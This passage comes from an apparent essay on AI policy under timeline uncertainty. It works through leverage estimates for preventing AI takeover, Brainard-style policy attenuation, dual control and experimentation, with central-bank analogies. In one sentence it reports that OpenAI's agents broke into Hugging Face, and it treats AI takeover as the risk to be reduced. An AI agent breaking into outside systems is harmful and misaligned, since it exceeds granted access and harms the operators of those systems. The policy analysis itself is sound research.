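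Climate economists have run into the same problem. In *Optimal Climate Policy* (2013), Benjamin Crost and Christian Traeger used a standard model of the economy and the climate in which the damage from warming is uncertain. They compared the average of many solutions, each treating the damage as known, with the solution for a planner who has to act without knowing it. The averages were the wrong size, and using them could even lead to stricter policy when uncertainty calls for weaker policy, or the reverse.

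### Where effort has the most leverage

Some of Ord's critics think that most people should prepare for early arrival, because their effort would make more difference in that case. Fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, the world would still resemble today's, and early arrival is probably more dangerous, leaving more risk to reduce. They add that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if it comes early.

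Forethought, the research group that published Ord's essay, examined this argument in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). It defines leverage as the impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a given time, so a planner should weight each date by its probability times its leverage. For work to prevent an AI takeover,

leverage = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover.

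People who favour short timelines tend to compare only the first factor. Two Forethought researchers estimated the second factor for three dates when AI might fully automate AI research, on a scale where 1 is a nearly ideal future.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Second researcher | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The 2027 figures are lower than the 2035 ones mainly because sudden progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 figures are also lower, because China is more likely to be leading by then, and both researchers think Chinese dominance would be more likely to leave power in very few hands.

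On these figures, if AI were equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2035, someone would need to be able to reduce the chance of takeover 1.29 to 1.54 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case to justify focusing on 2027. If 2027 were half as likely as 2035, they would need to reduce it about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet the condition for equally likely dates. Funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work that improves the future in other ways, the best dates to plan for are more than ten years away, because such work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which is more likely if AI arrives late.

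The numbers are weak evidence. The two researchers differ by a factor of three to five on every date, and they say they could easily have ranked 2027 and 2035 the other way round on another day. Their conceptual point is more persuasive, because preventing a takeover achieves less if the future then goes badly for another reason.

Even if early arrival has more leverage, it doesn't follow that everyone should work on it. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, effort has twice the leverage on early arrival, and the benefit in each case grows with the square root of the effort. If a community devotes a share x to early arrival, the total benefit is proportional to

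2 × √x + √(1 − x).

This is largest when x is 0.8, so a fifth of the effort should still go to late arrival. If the community already devotes 95% of its effort to early arrival, one more person would achieve more than twice as much by working on late arrival as on early arrival.

The dispute is therefore partly about what people are doing now. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi thinks people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Ord suspects something similar but concedes that he doesn't know everything people are working on. Counting the people and money behind current plans, grouped by when each plan is meant to help, would probably be more useful here than another timeline forecast.

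### The next six to twelve months

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) thinks most people without technical jobs in AI safety are planning too far ahead. After METR's report, he put his median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He expects AI to automate much of AI research during 2027. If the leading company does not learn to make its systems safe while that happens, in many cases the world can avoid catastrophe only through a pause or aggressive pacing that begins within 6 to 12 months.

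To bring this about, he recommends pressing the companies to slow down without government involvement or lobbying California for a law or executive order. Lobbying the federal government is a third option, but he thinks it is promising only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also wants outside researchers to develop the measurements that a pause would need, such as how companies divide their computing power. He still wants some people to work on making AI systems safe, in case no pause comes.

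Jurkovic's median has been as unstable as Kokotajlo's. When he wrote *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in December 2024, his median was 2027. He changed it to the end of 2029 in a note added in February 2026, and in November he changed it again to around the end of 2027.

His strategy doesn't depend entirely on his median, though. A campaign that succeeds within a year loses little value to early arrival under either his distribution or Ord's. But it may well fail. A five-year project with only a 20% chance of finishing before AI arrives is still the better choice if its expected benefit when finished in time is more than five times the campaign's expected benefit.

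### Matching measures to triggers

Governments can avoid some of these bets by waiting for a signal. Suppose a test after one year reveals whether AI will arrive in year 2 or year 10. The government can then adopt the three-year delay only in the early case. This halves the expected cost to c/2, so the policy is worth having whenever c is less than L, rather than only when c is less than half of L. But if the delay takes two years to pass into law, the signal comes too late to delay an arrival in year 2.

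Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different kinds of policy. Governments should base security measures on demonstrated AI capabilities. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so officials need access to it before release and should plan for the shorter plausible timelines. Support for research, infrastructure and training should continue whatever the forecasts show, because such programmes take years to mature and are costly to stop and restart.

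Governments can wait to help workers until they observe effects such as job losses and falling wages, but they have to set up retraining programmes and find money for unemployment insurance years in advance. Sarma and colleagues also warn that these measures may be inadequate if AI suddenly automates a broad range of office work.

They separate policies that depend on a timeline, such as strict near-term safety rules, from those that are useful on any timeline, such as building expertise in evaluating AI. Governments should adopt the second kind now and say openly which date the first kind assumes. Their triggers prompt a review rather than an automatic response, partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance. AI has already passed professional exams and spread to a huge number of users without any single milestone dramatically changing policy. That record is also evidence against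 relying on reviews, because governments had not committed to responding to those milestones and mostly didn't.

### When policy changes the distribution

Cottle Hunt and Caliendo's planner usually knows the distribution of dates and cannot change it. That is reasonable for a household waiting for an inheritance, because saving more doesn't make the money arrive later. Ord and Forethought also ask how best to act on a given distribution. But a government that caps computing power changes S(t). This is decision-dependent uncertainty, in which the probabilities depend on what the planner decides. The planner then chooses the discount as well as the preparations, and may also change the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet.

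This makes some supposedly safe measures less safe. Clark counts building chip factories and power plants as "no regret" actions, and Sarma and colleagues want support for innovation to continue regardless of timelines. Both could make advanced AI arrive sooner. If subsidies moved the later date in the example from 10 years to 4, society would be unready in both cases, and the expected loss would rise from half of L to all of it.

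It also means that people who prefer slow projects should care whether Jurkovic's campaign succeeds. In the original example, a five-year project has a 50% chance of finishing in time. If there is a 40% chance that governments or companies will delay AI by three years, no matter when it would otherwise have arrived, the project's chance rises to 70%.

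## Match the strength of policy to what is known of its effect

The delays in the examples so far lasted exactly as long as the government intended, but a real measure meant to slow AI by three years might slow it by one year or by five. In the 1960s the economist William Brainard worked out how this kind of uncertainty changes the best policy, and central bankers still argue about when his answer applies.

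### Brainard's result

In the running example, growth is y = 10 − b × u + e and the target is 6. Suppose the policy effect b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and is independent of the noise e, whose variance is s². The expected loss is

(4 − u)² + 0.25 × u² + s².

The first term is the squared distance between expected growth and the target. The second is the variance that restraint adds, since u multiplies any error in b. No policy changes the third term, so the losses below exclude it unless noted.

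Certainty-equivalent planning ignores the second term and chooses u = 4. The two terms together are smallest at

u = 4 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 3.2.

The expected loss is then 3.2, compared with 4.0 at u = 4 and 16 if the government does nothing. This is the attenuation result from *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967): a planner who is unsure of a policy's effect should act less strongly than the certainty-equivalent policy prescribes.

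To see why, suppose b is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. Restraint of 4 gives growth of 8 or 4, and the loss is 4 either way. Restraint of 3.2 gives growth of 8.4 or 5.2. The loss rises to 5.76 if the policy is weak but falls to 0.64 if it is strong. Lowering restraint changes growth three times as much when b is 1.5 as when it is 0.5, so it reduces the loss in the strong case by more than it raises the loss in the weak one.

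In his speech *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, Powell (2018), then chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared acting cautiously when a policy's effect is uncertain to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose potency is unknown. The Banque de France quotes a similar remark by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank: "in a dark room you move with tiny steps."

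How much smaller the dose should be depends on the standard deviation of b relative to its mean. If this ratio is r, the best policy is 1/(1 + r²) of the certainty-equivalent one. That is 99% when r is 0.1, 80% when it is 0.5, 50% when it is 1 and 20% when it is 2.

The correction matters most for policies that probably do little and might backfire. Suppose b has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, perhaps because a restriction could drive developers to countries with weaker rules. A certainty-equivalent planner treats the policy as weak but reliable, and so chooses a dose of 20, with an expected loss of 144. The best dose is 2, with an expected loss of 14.4, which is only 10% lower than the loss of 16 from doing nothing.

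When the government can act again each year, attenuation means approaching the target gradually. Suppose the excess over the target carries over and b takes a new random value every year. Each year the government then applies restraint equal to 80% of the remaining excess. It starts with 3.2, which leaves an expected excess of 0.8, and then applies about 0.64. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* shows more generally that gradual adjustment is optimal in a dynamic version of Brainard's problem. A licensing threshold suits this approach because an agency can tighten it in steps.

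### Why several instruments beat one

If a government knows exactly what effects its policies will have, it needs only one instrument to hit one target. Brainard found that when those effects are uncertain, the government should generally use every instrument available, even for a single target.

Suppose the government has two instruments, each with an effect of mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the two effects are independent. If it uses the same amount u of each, the expected loss is

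(4 − 2 × u)² + 2 × 0.25 × u².

The best amount of each instrument is 16/9, or about 1.78. The expected loss is also about 1.78, down from 3.2 with one instrument, because the errors partly cancel, as they do for an investor who holds shares in several companies. Since the combination is more reliable, the government can also use more restraint in total, about 3.56 instead of 3.2.

An instrument can be useful even if it is less reliable than the others. If the standard deviation of the second instrument's effect is 1, the best mix is about 2.67 of the first and 0.67 of the second, and the expected loss is 2.67. But setting up an instrument takes money and staff. Going from two equally good instruments to three lowers the expected loss by only about 0.55, so if each one costs 1 to set up, the government should stop at two.

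Compute limits, compulsory audits and funding for safety research are three such instruments. Compute limits reduce growth. Audits may delay releases and also make developers fix some dangerous faults. Safety funding has little effect on growth but increases how much growth society can handle. The calculation still applies to all three if the government measures the gap between growth and what society can handle, because each instrument narrows that gap.

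The benefit depends on whether the instruments fail for different reasons. The expected loss is about 2.53 if the two effects have a correlation of 0.5, but it is 3.2 again if they always rise and fall together, in which case the second instrument adds nothing. Compute limits and audits probably share weaknesses. A developer can escape both by moving abroad, and a government that loses its resolve may stop enforcing both. Safety research could fail because the problem is too hard, which has little to do with enforcement. Adding safety funding to a compute limit is therefore likely to reduce uncertainty more than adding a second rule for the same inspectors to enforce.

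Instruments that work in opposite circumstances are better still. A compute limit has the most effect if progress depends on ever larger training runs, and restrictions on using AI to do AI research have the most effect if it depends on automated research. If the correlation between their effects were −0.5, the expected loss would be about 0.94.

### When the policy effect and the noise move together

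Brainard knew that correlation between a policy's effect and the noise could change his result. Suppose b is 1.5 whenever the noise is +2, and 0.5 whenever it is −2. Restraint of 4, the certainty-equivalent dose, then gives growth of 10 − 6 + 2 = 6 in the first case and 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 in the second. That dose is right because the policy is stronger when the noise raises growth. If the noise were +3 or −3 instead, the best dose would be 4.4, which is more than a government certain of b would use.

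If the pairing is reversed, so that b is 0.5 when the noise is +2, restraint of 4 gives growth of either 10 or 2, and the best level of restraint falls to 2.4.

When growth is unexpectedly fast, a compute limit could restrain companies more or less than usual, depending on the cause. It restrains them more if they have bought more chips. It restrains them less if someone has found an algorithm that needs a tenth of the compute, and the government should then rely more on other instruments. Automated research complicates this because AI researchers run on chips. A limit on a company's *total* compute would restrict how many AI researchers it can run, but a limit on the size of a single training run would not.

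### When growth feeds on itself

A planner may also be unsure how strongly current growth drives later growth, and this can call for stronger action. In *Optimal monetary policy with uncertainty*, Craine (1979) modeled output as depending on its own previous level and on the growth of the money supply, and found that uncertainty about the effect of previous output made tighter money optimal. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, reached a similar conclusion about inflation. A central bank that doesn't know how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more aggressively, because this reduces later uncertainty about inflation. Uncertainty about the model's other parameters weakened the best response, as Brainard would have predicted.

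A two-year version of the running example shows how this works. The government knows that b is 1, can act only in the first year, and bears a cost of u² for its restraint. The excess over the target is 4 − u in the first year and a × (4 − u) in the second, where a is the strength of the feedback. Without noise, the expected loss is

u² + (4 − u)² + E[a²] × (4 − u)²,

where E[a²] is the average of a². If a is certain to be 1, the best restraint is about 2.67. If a is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its mean is still 1, but E[a²] doubles and the best restraint rises to 3. An excess that doubles causes four times the loss, which outweighs the equal chance that it disappears.

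This depends on restraint having a downside. If it had none, the government would remove the whole excess in the first year and leave nothing for the feedback to multiply. Söderström's result has the same limit, since the best policy for a central bank that cares only about inflation, and not about output, is certainty-equivalent.

Craine's planner also had only one target, yet Craine found that uncertainty called for stronger action. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, traces the disagreement to a step in the algebra. Söderström first measures inflation as a distance from its long-run average, which is also the target, and then assumes that persistence is independent of the shocks. When inflation is on target, that distance is zero, so uncertain persistence adds no uncertainty about next year's inflation. If the independence assumption is instead applied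 to the level of inflation, uncertain persistence makes next year's inflation uncertain even when inflation is on target, and the central bank should set a higher interest rate than it would under certainty. Pinkwart concludes that neither assumption is right in general. How the central bank should respond depends on the covariance between persistence and the inflation shock.

### Which case fits AI

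AI that speeds up AI research resembles Craine's case more than Söderström's. A system that writes good research code speeds up development of the next system whether or not the government had planned for that level of capability, so the feedback acts on all growth, not just the excess over a target.

Suppose growth in the second year, before any restraint, is a times growth in the first, and a has a variance of 0.2. Restraint is free again, and in the second year the government can offset whatever growth it expects. It cannot offset the surprise, which adds 0.2 × y² to the loss, where y is growth in the first year. The government should therefore minimise

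(y − 6)² + 0.2 × y²,

which gives growth of 5 and restraint of 5. It holds growth below the level it would otherwise prefer, because faster growth now would make next year harder to predict.

AI policy involves both kinds of uncertainty, and they have opposite effects on the best level of restraint. Nobody knows precisely how strong the feedback is, as METR's wide interval for the recent speed-up shows, or how much effect most AI policies have. The table shows the best level of restraint in the earlier two-year example, where restraint has a downside, assuming that the feedback and the policy effect are independent. The mean feedback is 1 in every column.

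| | Feedback certain to be 1 | Feedback 0 or 2, equal chance | Feedback 4 with a 25% chance, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy effect known to be 1 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Policy effect of mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.29 | 2.53 | 2.76 |

When both are moderately uncertain, Brainard's effect is larger, and the best restraint is 2.53 instead of 2.67. A small chance of very strong feedback reverses this. But however uncertain the feedback becomes, the best restraint never exceeds 3.2 in the bottom row, whereas it approaches 4 in the top row. So fear of runaway feedback is a reason for the government to push hardest on the measures whose effects it knows best.

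Central bankers have faced this choice. In August 2022, when inflation was high, *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility* (Schnabel, 2022) argued that the European Central Bank should act forcefully, partly because nobody knew how persistent the inflation would be. It cited the economist Carl Walsh's advice to assume that inflation is persistent, since underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating it. The same advice seems sensible for AI feedback. A government that overestimates the feedback loses some of the benefits of AI for a while, but if it underestimates the feedback, the excess may grow beyond what any available policy can remove.

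Caution can also backfire when others expect it. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, accept Brainard's principle as good general advice but argue that it biases central banks towards doing too little. A weak response looks best if the bank treats the public's inflation expectations as fixed, but the weak response changes those expectations. Similarly, AI companies that expect weak limits might order more chips and start larger projects, leaving the government with more growth to restrain.

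### What the squared loss hides

"Caution" in Brainard's sense means restraining AI less and so accepting faster AI development. That advice depends on the squared loss, and many people who worry about AI would call it reckless.

Suppose again that b is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, but growth above the target is four times as bad as growth below it. The best restraint is now about 4.3, more than the certainty-equivalent 4. If growth above the target is three times as bad, the best restraint is exactly 4, and at any higher ratio, uncertainty about b raises it. Powell made a similar exception for central banks, saying that doing too little does more harm than doing too much when the aim is to avoid a severe event such as a financial crisis.

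The example also assumes that the government knows growth would average 10 without restraint. That is why uncertainty about the effect of restraint moves the best policy towards no restraint. If restraint of 4 had been in force for years and growth had settled at 6, the government would instead be uncertain about the effect of lifting it. If it then decided it could cope with growth of 8, it should lift only 1.6 units at first, although lifting 2 would bring growth to 8 on average. Brainard's argument supports small departures from familiar conditions, but nobody has experience of growth driven by automated AI research.

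Finally, Brainard's planner acts once and learns nothing. A government that will have to set policy again next year might reasonably use more restraint than 3.2, because stronger restraint would make b easier to distinguish from the noise.

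## Choose policies partly for what they reveal

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that anyone controlling a system they don't fully understand has reason to act on it both to move it towards the target and to learn how it responds. He called this *dual control*. Someone driving an unfamiliar car in snow taps the brakes before they need to stop, which slows the journey a little but shows them how much distance to leave. The two aims often conflict, because the action that currently looks best may reveal very little.

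### When an action changes what the planner will know

In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) made Feldbaum's idea precise. An action has a *dual effect* if it changes both the state and the planner's later uncertainty about it. Unknown parameters count as part of the state here, so restraint that makes the policy effect b easier to estimate has a dual effect.

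They also distinguished two kinds of planner. A *feedback* planner uses every measurement so far but chooses today's action as if no more were coming. A *closed-loop* planner also accounts for future measurements and how today's action will affect them, so only it can choose an action in order to learn from it.

Their main theorem covers linear systems with quadratic loss, where the measurements may be distorted in any way. They claimed that certainty-equivalent planning is optimal if, and only if, the planner's actions don't affect the variance of its later estimates. Decades later, Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found a mistake in the proof of the "only if" half. Certainty-equivalent planning is still optimal when actions don't affect that variance, but it can also be optimal when they do.

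Their counterexample is easy to restate for AI. Suppose an evaluation shows only whether capability is above or below a threshold. The government wants capability to be at the threshold, and its best estimate is that it is already there. Under certainty equivalence, the government should do nothing. Doing nothing also makes the evaluation as informative as possible, since pushing capability to one side would make the result easier to guess in advance. This works only because the government's target happens to be the evaluation's threshold. When a policy's effect is unknown, a planner usually can't learn about it without trying the policy.

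### A year of restraint as an experiment

In the running example, growth is y = 10 − b × u + e and the target is 6. Let b be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, and let the noise e be uniform on [−4, 4], so that every value in that range is equally likely. At the end of the year the government sees growth but not the noise. Growth will be

between 6 − 0.5u and 14 − 0.5u if b is 0.5,

between 6 − 1.5u and 14 − 1.5u if b is 1.5.

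Both ranges are 8 wide, and the second is lower by u. If u is 2, for example, the ranges are 5 to 13 and 3 to 11. Growth of 12 would prove that the policy is weak, and growth of 4 would prove that it is strong. Growth from 5 to 11 is equally likely in both cases, so the government's belief would stay at 50–50. Whichever value of b is true, growth falls outside the overlap with probability u/8, which is 25% here.

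Now suppose the government faces the same problem again in a second year. If it has learned b, it chooses u = 4/b and has no loss apart from the noise, which no policy affects and which the losses below leave out. If it hasn't, the best it can do is Brainard's cautious 3.2, with an expected loss of 3.2. Seen from the first year, the expected loss in the second is

3.2 × (1 − u/8) = 3.2 − 0.4u.

Each unit of restraint in the first year therefore buys information worth 0.4. The total expected loss is

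(4 − u)² + 0.25u² + 3.2 − 0.4u.

This is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2 × (4 − u) + 0.5u − 0.4 = 0, so 2.5u = 8.4 and u = 3.36.

The chance to learn raises the best restraint only from 3.2 to 3.36, and the total expected loss falls from 5.12 to about 5.09.

The benefit is much larger if the government has a single year to learn something it will use for a long time. Suppose it has one trial year before it signs a treaty that fixes the level of restraint for the next ten. Anything it discovers after signing comes too late. The later loss is now ten times as large, 32 − 4u, and the condition becomes

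2.5u = 8 + 4, so u = 4.8.

This is more than 4, the dose a government would choose if it were certain that b was 1. Growth in the trial year averages 5.2, below the target, and the expected loss for that year doubles from 3.2 to 6.4. But the expected loss over all eleven years falls from 22.4 to 19.2.

With n later years, the best restraint in the trial year is 3.2 + 0.16n, capped at 8, where the government is sure to learn b. This exceeds the certainty-equivalent dose when n is more than 5. The later years count for less if advanced AI may arrive first and make the treaty irrelevant. If the chance of arrival is 25% each year, ten later years are worth only about 2.8, and the best restraint in the trial year falls from 4.8 to about 3.65. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for accepting a worse trial year to learn b.

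### Beliefs as part of the state

Most governments could go on learning after the first year. The general way to plan for this is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let p stand for the planner's beliefs about everything it doesn't know, and let V(x, p) be the lowest expected loss from now on when the state is x. Then

V(x, p) = min over u of E[ loss(x, u) + V(x′, p′) ].

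Here x′ is the next state, and p′ is the planner's belief after seeing x′ and applying Bayes' rule. Since u affects p′ as well as x′, a planner who solves this equation gives information the correct weight.

The running example is simple enough to solve by hand, because the government either knows b or still believes the chances are even. Let V(n) be the expected loss over n remaining years if it doesn't yet know b:

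V(n) = min over u of [ (4 − u)² + 0.25u² + (1 − u/8) × V(n − 1) ].

The calculation starts from the last year, where V(1) is 3.2, and works backwards. The best restraint with n years left is 3.2 + V(n − 1)/20. With ten later years, V(10) is about 7.53, so the best restraint in the first year is 3.58. This is well below the 4.8 in the treaty example because a government that can also learn next year has less reason to add restraint now in order to learn. The best first-year restraint stays at about 3.58 for longer horizons.

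Realistic problems are much harder to solve. Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* studies a planner who knows neither the level of the outcome without intervention nor the effect of the intervention. Even if the planner's beliefs follow a normal distribution, describing them takes five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance). If each can take 100 values, a table of V has ten billion entries, and each entry requires a separate minimisation. With ten unknown parameters, the beliefs alone take 65 numbers.

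A cleverer description of the beliefs seldom helps, as Tse (1974) explains in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*. Outside special cases such as linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, an exact description is either infinitely long or grows with every measurement, and V has no formula.

### Approximate methods

Planners therefore use approximations, most of which lose some or all of the value of deliberate learning. The table shows three of them applied to a version of the running example that has ten later years and lets the government learn in any year.

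| Method | Restraint in the first year | Expected loss over eleven years |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent re-planning | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Caution with passive learning | 3.20 | 7.97 |
| Rollout, starting from the cautious rule | 3.60 | 7.54 |
| Exact solution | 3.58 | 7.54 |

*Certainty-equivalent re-planning* works as before, with the estimate of b updated each year. Under *caution with passive learning*, the planner allows for its uncertainty, as Brainard's does, but assumes it will never learn anything more. When it learns something, it revises its beliefs and makes the same assumption again. In the example, the two methods perform almost equally well. The certainty-equivalent planner does worse in each year before it discovers b, but because it acts more strongly, it has a 50% chance of discovering b each year, compared with 40% for the cautious planner.

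Simulations show that the gap between passive and deliberate learning can be far larger. Tse tested a system with six unknown parameters and gave the planner twenty steps to reach a target. The average loss was 114 with certainty-equivalent re-planning and 14 with an approximate form of dual control, compared with 6 for a planner who knew the parameters. When he made the task harder, the loss with certainty-equivalent re-planning fell to 104, because the planner had to act more strongly before the end and this happened to reveal more about the system. The averages come from only twenty runs with one set of true parameters, and Tse had helped to develop the dual control method.

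Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, ran a larger test, and its results were less favorable to dual control. They simulated seven versions of a two-period problem with an unknown policy effect, running each version 10,000 times for every method. In five versions, caution with passive learning came within half a percent of the best achievable loss. Their own approximation to dual control did worse than simple caution in six.

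The exception was a case where the policy effect was zero on average but could be positive or negative. Cautious and certainty-equivalent planners would both do nothing in the first period and so learn nothing, for a loss of 24.10. The best policy was to act anyway and observe the result, which reduced the loss to 17.60.

Some AI policies may be like this. Suppose a restriction is equally likely to slow AI (b = 1) or to speed it up by driving developers to countries with weaker rules (b = −1). A cautious government would do nothing, lose 16 every year and never learn which effect the restriction has. With the same noise as before, trying the restriction for one year at u = 4 would reveal the answer. The expected loss would be 32 in that year and zero afterwards, compared with 48 over three years of doing nothing.

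*Rollout* is a simple way to account for some of the value of learning. The planner starts with an easy rule, such as Brainard's. For each possible first action, it simulates many futures in which it takes that action, updates its beliefs and then follows the easy rule. It chooses the action with the lowest average loss, and repeats the process next period. In the running example, this gives almost exactly the right answer. Rollout is probably the most practical of these methods for a government, because it needs only a simulator and the AI Futures Project's step-by-step model of the leading company could be a starting point.

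*Model predictive control* means repeatedly re-planning over a limited horizon, with explicit limits on what may happen. For example, a government might require the chance of growth above 12 to stay below 1%. In the first year of the running example, meeting that limit would take restraint of at least 3.68. The usual versions don't account for future learning, so a planner who wants to experiment has to add a reward for information or require some variation in policy.

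In a *partially observed Markov decision process*, the true state is hidden, actions change it with known probabilities, and the planner sees only noisy signals. It is a Bellman problem whose state includes the planner's beliefs, usually over a short list of possible hidden states. Computers can often solve such problems approximately by calculating V only for beliefs the planner is likely to hold. A government could list three possible strengths of feedback from AI to AI research and two for the effect of its policy, making six hidden states. That problem is manageable, but the quality of the answer depends on the quality of the list.

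### Facts that arrive only if the government asks for them

In all these examples the government learns by watching growth. It could also choose measures that reveal a fact directly. Operations researchers plan for such choices with *scenario trees*. Each branching point is a moment when the planner learns something, and each path from the root to a tip is a scenario, meaning one complete way the future could go. The main rule is that a planner who can't yet distinguish two scenarios must act the same way in both.

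In the standard method, the modeller draws the tree before making any decisions. In 1998 Tore Jonsbråten, Roger Wets and David Woodruff showed how to solve a class of problems in which the planner's decisions change the tree. Vikas Goel and Ignacio Grossmann later developed the approach for companies planning offshore gas fields. A company doesn't know how much gas a field holds until it invests there, so its choice of where to build first determines what it learns and when.

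This work separates two kinds of decision-dependent uncertainty. Some decisions change the probabilities on the tree's branches but not its shape. For example, chip subsidies might raise the chance that AI arrives within two years from 50% to 70%. Other decisions change when the planner learns which branch it is on. Drilling shows how much gas is in the ground without changing the amount, so the tree branches earlier.

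Suppose the government can make developers report how they use their computing power. If it does, it will learn b after one year, whatever level of restraint it has chosen. Otherwise it will learn b only after two. Let a be 1 if it adopts the reporting rule and 0 if not, and let M be a large number. The second-year policies must then satisfy

−M × a ≤ u(weak) − u(strong) ≤ M × a.

Without reporting, the middle term has to be zero, so the government must use the same restraint whether the policy is weak or strong. It chooses a restraint of 3.2 and expects a loss of 3.2. With reporting, it can choose 8 if the policy is weak and about 2.67 if it is strong, and the expected loss falls to zero. The reporting rule is worth adopting if it adds less than 3.2 to the loss, even though it doesn't slow AI.

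Many AI policies change both the probabilities of outcomes and when evidence about them arrives. A halt to the largest training runs makes a sudden jump in capability less likely for a while, but it also delays what evaluators can learn from new models. Planners who model only one of these effects will misjudge the value of the halt.

These trees also grow quickly. Ten unknown true-or-false facts give 1,024 scenarios and more than 500,000 pairs of scenarios that the planner may or may not be able to tell apart, each of which has to be checked. Goel and Grossmann showed that checking only the pairs that differ in a single fact is enough, which leaves 5,120. Probabilities that depend on decisions cause a different difficulty. The planner then has to multiply one quantity that depends on its choice by another, so the fast methods for linear problems no longer apply.

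### What central banks could gain by experimenting

Economists have spent decades asking whether central banks should experiment. In 1972 Edward Prescott calculated the best policy for a planner who was uncertain only about the policy's effect, and found that experimenting made little difference unless the uncertainty was very high. But when Wieland added a second unknown, the level of the outcome without intervention, the best policy included substantial experimentation for a wide range of beliefs. This policy greatly increased both the speed of learning and the later payoffs.

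A planner with two unknowns can get stuck. Suppose restraint carries a penalty of u², and the government is convinced that growth would be 10 without restraint and that b is 1. It minimises (4 − u)² + u², so it chooses u = 2 and predicts growth of 8. Growth would actually be 12 without restraint, and b is 2, so growth averages 12 − 2 × 2 = 8, as predicted. The best choice would be u = 2.4, but the government has no reason to try it because its forecasts keep coming true.

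Wieland's *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning* (1999) applied the idea to Germany after reunification, when the central bank was suddenly unsure how its policy worked. In his simulations, a bank that didn't experiment could let money growth and inflation stay too high for a long time, as happened in Germany. The best learning policy made this less likely and stabilised the economy significantly better.

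The amount of experimentation is usually moderate. In *Central Bank Learning and Monetary Policy*, Tesfaselassie found that the best learning policy always lay between the cautious policy and the certainty-equivalent one, as 3.58 lies between 3.2 and 4. But the best policy can also go beyond both, as it does in the treaty example and in one of Bar-Shalom and Tse's seven cases, where the best first action was 0.85, compared with 0.49 for the cautious policy and 0.34 for the certainty-equivalent one.

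The best-known sceptical result is in Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*. Their central bank has two models of the US economy that fit the data from 1948 to 1963 about equally well. In one, associated with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, higher inflation reduces unemployment. In the other, associated with Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation does, so raising expected inflation does not reduce unemployment. They solved one Bellman equation for a bank that experiments and another for one that learns from events but never sets policy in order to learn.

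Experimenting improved the expected result by less than 1% in their main case. It shortened the bank's average time to identify the right model by about two years, or roughly 10%. When the bank began with even odds on the two models, the median wait was 39 quarters with experiments and 45 without if the Samuelson–Solow model was true. If the Lucas model was true, the median was 87 quarters with experiments and 93 without. In the final version, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007) attribute the small gain to random shocks, which were large enough to provide plenty of accidental experiments.

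The gain was larger when the bank cared more about inflation, because its ordinary policy then varied less and the bank learned less from it. Starting beliefs mattered even more. A bank that was 99% sure of the Samuelson–Solow model when Lucas was right took 97 quarters to discover its mistake, even with experiments. A bank that was 99% sure of Lucas when Samuelson and Solow were right took 247 quarters, or about 62 years. A bank that thinks inflation can't reduce unemployment keeps inflation near zero, so it sees almost no evidence to the contrary. A government convinced that restraint has no effect on AI would be in the same position.

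Some economists oppose all deliberate experiments. Cogley and colleagues quote Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, who said that nobody should experiment on a real economy just to get better estimates, and Lucas, who thought grand social experiments were "best admired at a distance". They also object that the best experiment is hard to find and that many others would do worse than not experimenting. Svensson and Williams (2008) found that learning didn't always help, partly because in their model the public learns whatever the central bank learns. If a government learned from a trial that its compute limit was weak, developers would learn it too.

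### When experiments are dangerous

The sceptical result depends on accidental experiments, which AI policy may not provide. A central bank always has some interest rate and changes it often. Most governments have never limited training compute, and in the running example a government learns nothing about b while u = 0, however long it waits. AI planners also have less time. When Cogley and colleagues' bank began with even odds, its median wait was about 10 years if Samuelson and Solow were right and about 22 if Lucas was, even with experiments. Many forecasters expect advanced AI in less than ten years. Both points make deliberate experiments more valuable for AI than for monetary policy.

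But a failed experiment with AI could be much worse than a few years of higher inflation. Suppose restraint of 4 has been in force for years and growth has settled at an average of 6. The government wants to learn b. It could relax restraint by 2, which would make average growth 6 + 2b, or tighten it by 2, which would make average growth 6 − 2b. With the same noise as before, either change has a 25% chance of revealing b and adds 5 to the expected squared loss.

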